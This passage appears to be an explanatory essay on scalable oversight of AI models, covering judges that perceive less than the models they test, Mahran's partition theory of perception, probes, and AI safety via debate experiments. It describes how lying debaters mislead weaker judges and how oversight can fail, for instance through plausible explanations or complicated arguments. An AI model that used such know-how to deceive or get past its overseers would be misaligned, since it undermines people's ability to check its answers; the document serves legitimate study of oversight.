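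An overseer can't create a new patient with a known disease, so they have to rely on records. Random mistakes in the records lower a model's score but don't create a false pass. If one record in ten is wrong at random, even a perfect perceiver will agree with only about 90% of them. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model could learn the pattern.

Someone who only reads about the test has less reason to believe the result. *ZKPs* points out that a written transcript of such a test proves nothing to outsiders, because a dishonest judge could have made it up. A regulator who receives a company's test results has to trust whoever chose the items and kept the answers hidden, so it would be safer for the regulator to do both.

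### Perception as a grouping of inputs

The colour-blind man could mark his friend's answers only because he knew which ball he had shown. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) examines what a judge can establish by looking alone. It describes an observer's perception as a partition of all possible inputs into groups, where two inputs are in the same group if the observer can't tell them apart.

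In one example, three observers each have a different way of grouping four balls: a large red one, a large green one, a small red one and a small green one.

| Observer | Groups |
|---|---|
| Colour-blind judge | large red and large green; small red and small green |
| Friend who sees colour and size | each ball on its own |
| Stranger who sees colour but not size | large red and small red; large green and small green |

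The friend's partition is finer than the judge's, because she makes every distinction he makes and more. The judge's and the stranger's partitions can't be ranked this way, because each person makes a distinction the other doesn't.

Mahran assumes that an observer's reply depends only on what the observer perceives, so someone who can't tell two balls apart must reply to both in the same way. The paper then defines an "echo test", in which the judge hands a stranger a ball and the stranger has to hand back one that looks the same to the judge. If a stranger who can't see size gets the large red ball and later the small red one, he hands back the same ball both times. The judge can see size, so the judge notices a mistake at least once.

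This is why a judge can refute a false claim to see a difference. If the stranger says he can tell large balls from small ones, a judge who sees size can prove him wrong by testing him on both. The stranger could pass by replying at random, but Mahran calculates how unlikely that is. If the stranger hands back a large ball with probability *p*, he passes the test on the large ball with probability *p* and the test on the small one with probability at most 1 − *p*. His chance of passing both is at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than ¼. After ten tests on each ball, the chance is at most (¼)¹⁰, or about one in a million, the same as in 20 rounds of the two-ball test.

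A pass shows only a minimum ability. When the friend receives a large red ball, she can hand back any large ball. Another colour-blind person would do the same, and the judge would see no difference between their replies. A pass shows that each of them can tell large from small, but not whether either can see colour. Mahran proves that no other test the judge can mark by sight would reveal more about which balls they can tell apart. Harder questions don't help if the judge can't see what distinguishes a good answer from a bad one. The paper gives the example of a judge who marks worked solutions by reading only the final answer. However many solutions that judge marks, the results can't show whether a student noticed a flaw in the reasoning.

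The friend might see the difference but hand back the wrong ball because she misunderstood the instructions. Unless someone uses everything they perceive, their failure doesn't show that they can't see a difference.

### When a probe finds nothing

Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a program that reads its internal numbers. Here too, if a probe gives different results for two inputs, the network must represent them differently, but if the results are the same, the probe may have lost the difference, as one of Cajas and colleagues' methods apparently did with race. Suppose a network represents one photograph by the numbers (1, 3) and another by (2, 2). A probe that adds the two numbers gets 4 for both photographs and misses the difference. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets −2 for one photograph and 0 for the other, so it detects the difference.

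*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) describes the same mistake in tests of AI models that judge other models' answers about images. To find out whether such a judge uses the image, researchers edit the image but not the text and see whether the verdict changes. A judge that looks at the image but can't perceive the edit will give the same verdict as before, and so will a judge that never looks, so a low score could come from either.

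Mahran's theory also explains when adding another judge helps. Together, the colour-blind judge and the stranger can tell all four balls apart. A second colour-blind judge adds no new distinctions, though averaging two opinions may still reduce careless mistakes. By the same reasoning, ten radiologists with the same training may make fewer distinctions than one radiologist and one specialist who measures tissue texture.

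### A record instead of sight

The two-ball judge seems to escape Mahran's limit, because he successfully marks answers about a difference he can't see. He remembers which hand held the ball he showed and checks the friend's answer against that record. In Mahran's terms, the judge perceives a ball together with a hand, while the friend sees only the ball. The judge can therefore separate "the ball from my left hand" from "the ball from my right hand" even though the balls look the same to him.

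The proof that exposed the stranger still works here. It requires two inputs that the person can't tell apart, no reply that is right for both, and correct marking, which the judge can do either by looking at the ball or by reading a note. A second colour-blind person who claimed to see colours would pass every echo test this judge could set, but would probably fail the two-ball test within a few rounds.

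An overseer can use records to test only the distinctions that someone recorded. Hospital files list patients' sex, so an overseer who sees no difference between men's and women's retinas can still test whether a model can tell them apart. The overseer can't use those files to test whether the model relies on an unrecorded quirk of the camera. Passing the test also shows only the minimum that the model can distinguish, because it may separate the photographs in many other ways that nobody wrote down.

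The theory makes the strong assumptions that the person or model carries no memory from one test to the next, and that the judge tests both inputs in a pair that the person or model confuses. Mahran does not calculate how many tests it would take to find such a pair among millions of images. Copying also counts as perception, so a photocopier would pass an echo test on documents without being able to read. The paper therefore treats the ability to tell inputs apart as necessary for skill at a task, but not sufficient.

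The least realistic assumption is that an observer either can or can't tell two inputs apart. People in Veerabadran and colleagues' trials sided with the networks 52% of the time, which fits neither description. Mahran leaves such partial perception as an open problem. The formula for the two-ball test handles it better because it uses only the number of right answers.

### Debating a picture the judge cannot see

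Sometimes the overseer has no record to check the model's claim against. If a model flags an early tumour in a scan taken this morning, the doctor has to decide what to do before there is a later diagnosis that could serve as a label. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

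One experiment tested debate on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from only four or six of its inked pixels, chosen at random. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one inked pixel each, and could choose misleading pixels but not fake them. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. In another version, the program arguing for a wrong digit didn't have to name one in advance, and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

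| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's summary compares the second column with the last, which makes debate look better than it was, because the judge chose among ten digits without a debate but between only two once the liar had named a digit. The third column is a fairer comparison because the judge again had ten options. There, debate raised the judge's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six, even though the liar chose half of the pixels.

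In the last column, Irving and colleagues let the liar try all nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. With six pixels, the honest side still beat all nine on 88.9% of the pictures. Making the liar commit to one digit in advance evidently helps the judge a great deal.

Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers think these lies worked because of the rules. An honest debater could have exposed a false 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only inked pixels. A judge can therefore be misled because the honest side isn't allowed to show the evidence that would expose a lie.

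The debaters in this experiment were search programs that could try thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, and no people took part. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. In their example, the honest debater says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below that spot. The argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

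### Judges without the text

Most later experiments used written stories. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first two studies with human debaters and judges found no significant improvement from debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) then reported a benefit on questions from the same collection of stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three differences that may explain the change: in the 2023 study, the debates lasted until the judge was ready to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read the story at all. But the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

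Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judge, who could not, had to choose between two answers to a question about it. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked the exact ones as verified. For comparison, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

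| What the judge had | AI judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

People who can read the stories answer about 89% of such questions correctly, and probably more of the ones used here, so the human judges came close to what they could have achieved by reading. But the human test used only 47 questions. The AI judge became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the single adviser more persuasive. The single-adviser result matters in practice because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, an overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

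Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence. Without the quotation checker, a lying debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever shows the coin.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, with AI models as debaters and judges. When the judge couldn't see the source article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but letting the judge read the article helped more. When the debaters had no article either and their only advantage was being more capable than the judge, debate helped little or not at all. Withholding a text is therefore an imperfect stand-in for superhuman perception. A judge can understand a quotation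 from an article it hasn't read, but it may not understand evidence that depends on a perception it lacks, even when shown that evidence directly.

### Judges without the image

Kenton and colleagues also included questions about images, and debate made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy (p = 0.11). The judge was the same model as the debaters and could see the image too, so this result is little evidence about judges who see less. They asked only 128 such questions, which may also have been too few to detect a moderate benefit.

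*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the overseer's problem. Two models that could see an image debated a question about it, and a judge that could read only text decided between them. On several tasks, the judge's decisions were more accurate than either model's own answers. But each debater defended only an answer it had reached itself, so the experiment didn't include a deliberate liar. And if both models misread the image in the same way, the judge had no disagreement to settle.

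Judges that can see the image may also be misled. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges accept wrong answers about images when a plausible explanation accompanies them. The explanation could outweigh what the judges saw, even though they were using the images. With blank images in place of the real ones, they got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

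People may be better judges of a debate than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured judges' beliefs before and after the debate, and found that people corrected their mistakes while weaker models did not. The many experiments that use a weak model in place of a person may therefore underestimate how much debate can help human overseers.

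### Evidence in pieces and evidence spread thin

Debate works best when the debaters can narrow a large disagreement to something small enough for the judge to check. Suppose two debaters disagree about the number of dark pixels in a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The first gives a count for each half of the picture. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the second debater says which. The first then divides that half and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After 20 steps, a false total has led to a false claim about a single pixel, which the judge can check without seeing the rest of the picture. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to splitting a hard task into parts that a person can manage.

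A diffuse signal, spread thinly over the whole input, is much harder to debate. Suppose an image contains 400 independent clues, and each points to the right answer 55% of the time. Someone who counts all 400 and goes with the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But in a typical image, about 180 clues point the wrong way. If each debater may reveal three, the liar can easily find three that support the lie, so the judge sees three clues on each side and learns nothing from them.

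The debaters could argue about the count instead. The honest debater says that 220 of the 400 clues point to a woman, and the liar has to say which half of that count is wrong. They keep halving the disputed part in this way and reach a single clue in at most nine steps. This works only if the judge can check each clue and the clues combine in a simple way. Irving and colleagues say the method works perfectly when the pieces of evidence only have to be added up, but may not work in general.

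Yamashita and colleagues' 42 measurements of the retina meet both conditions, because a person can take each one and the regression combines them in a weighted sum. Two debaters could settle whether someone had calculated the score correctly. The judge would still need a record of patients' sex to know whether a high score means "woman", because the researchers learned the weights from photographs of patients whose sex they knew.

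The image networks that do better than this regression meet neither condition. Nobody can list the clues they use, and the effect of one pixel may depend on thousands of others. The same is true of most of what the sudden-death network detects in heart recordings, where nearly every lead carries some of the signal. A debater defending such a prediction could show the judge a patch of retina or a single heartbeat, but the judge could not tell whether it supported the claim.

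An honest debater can lose even when the argument divides into small steps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes earlier experiments in which dishonest debaters built long, complicated arguments. The honest debaters couldn't give a short, simple rebuttal, so the judge had no small claim to check.
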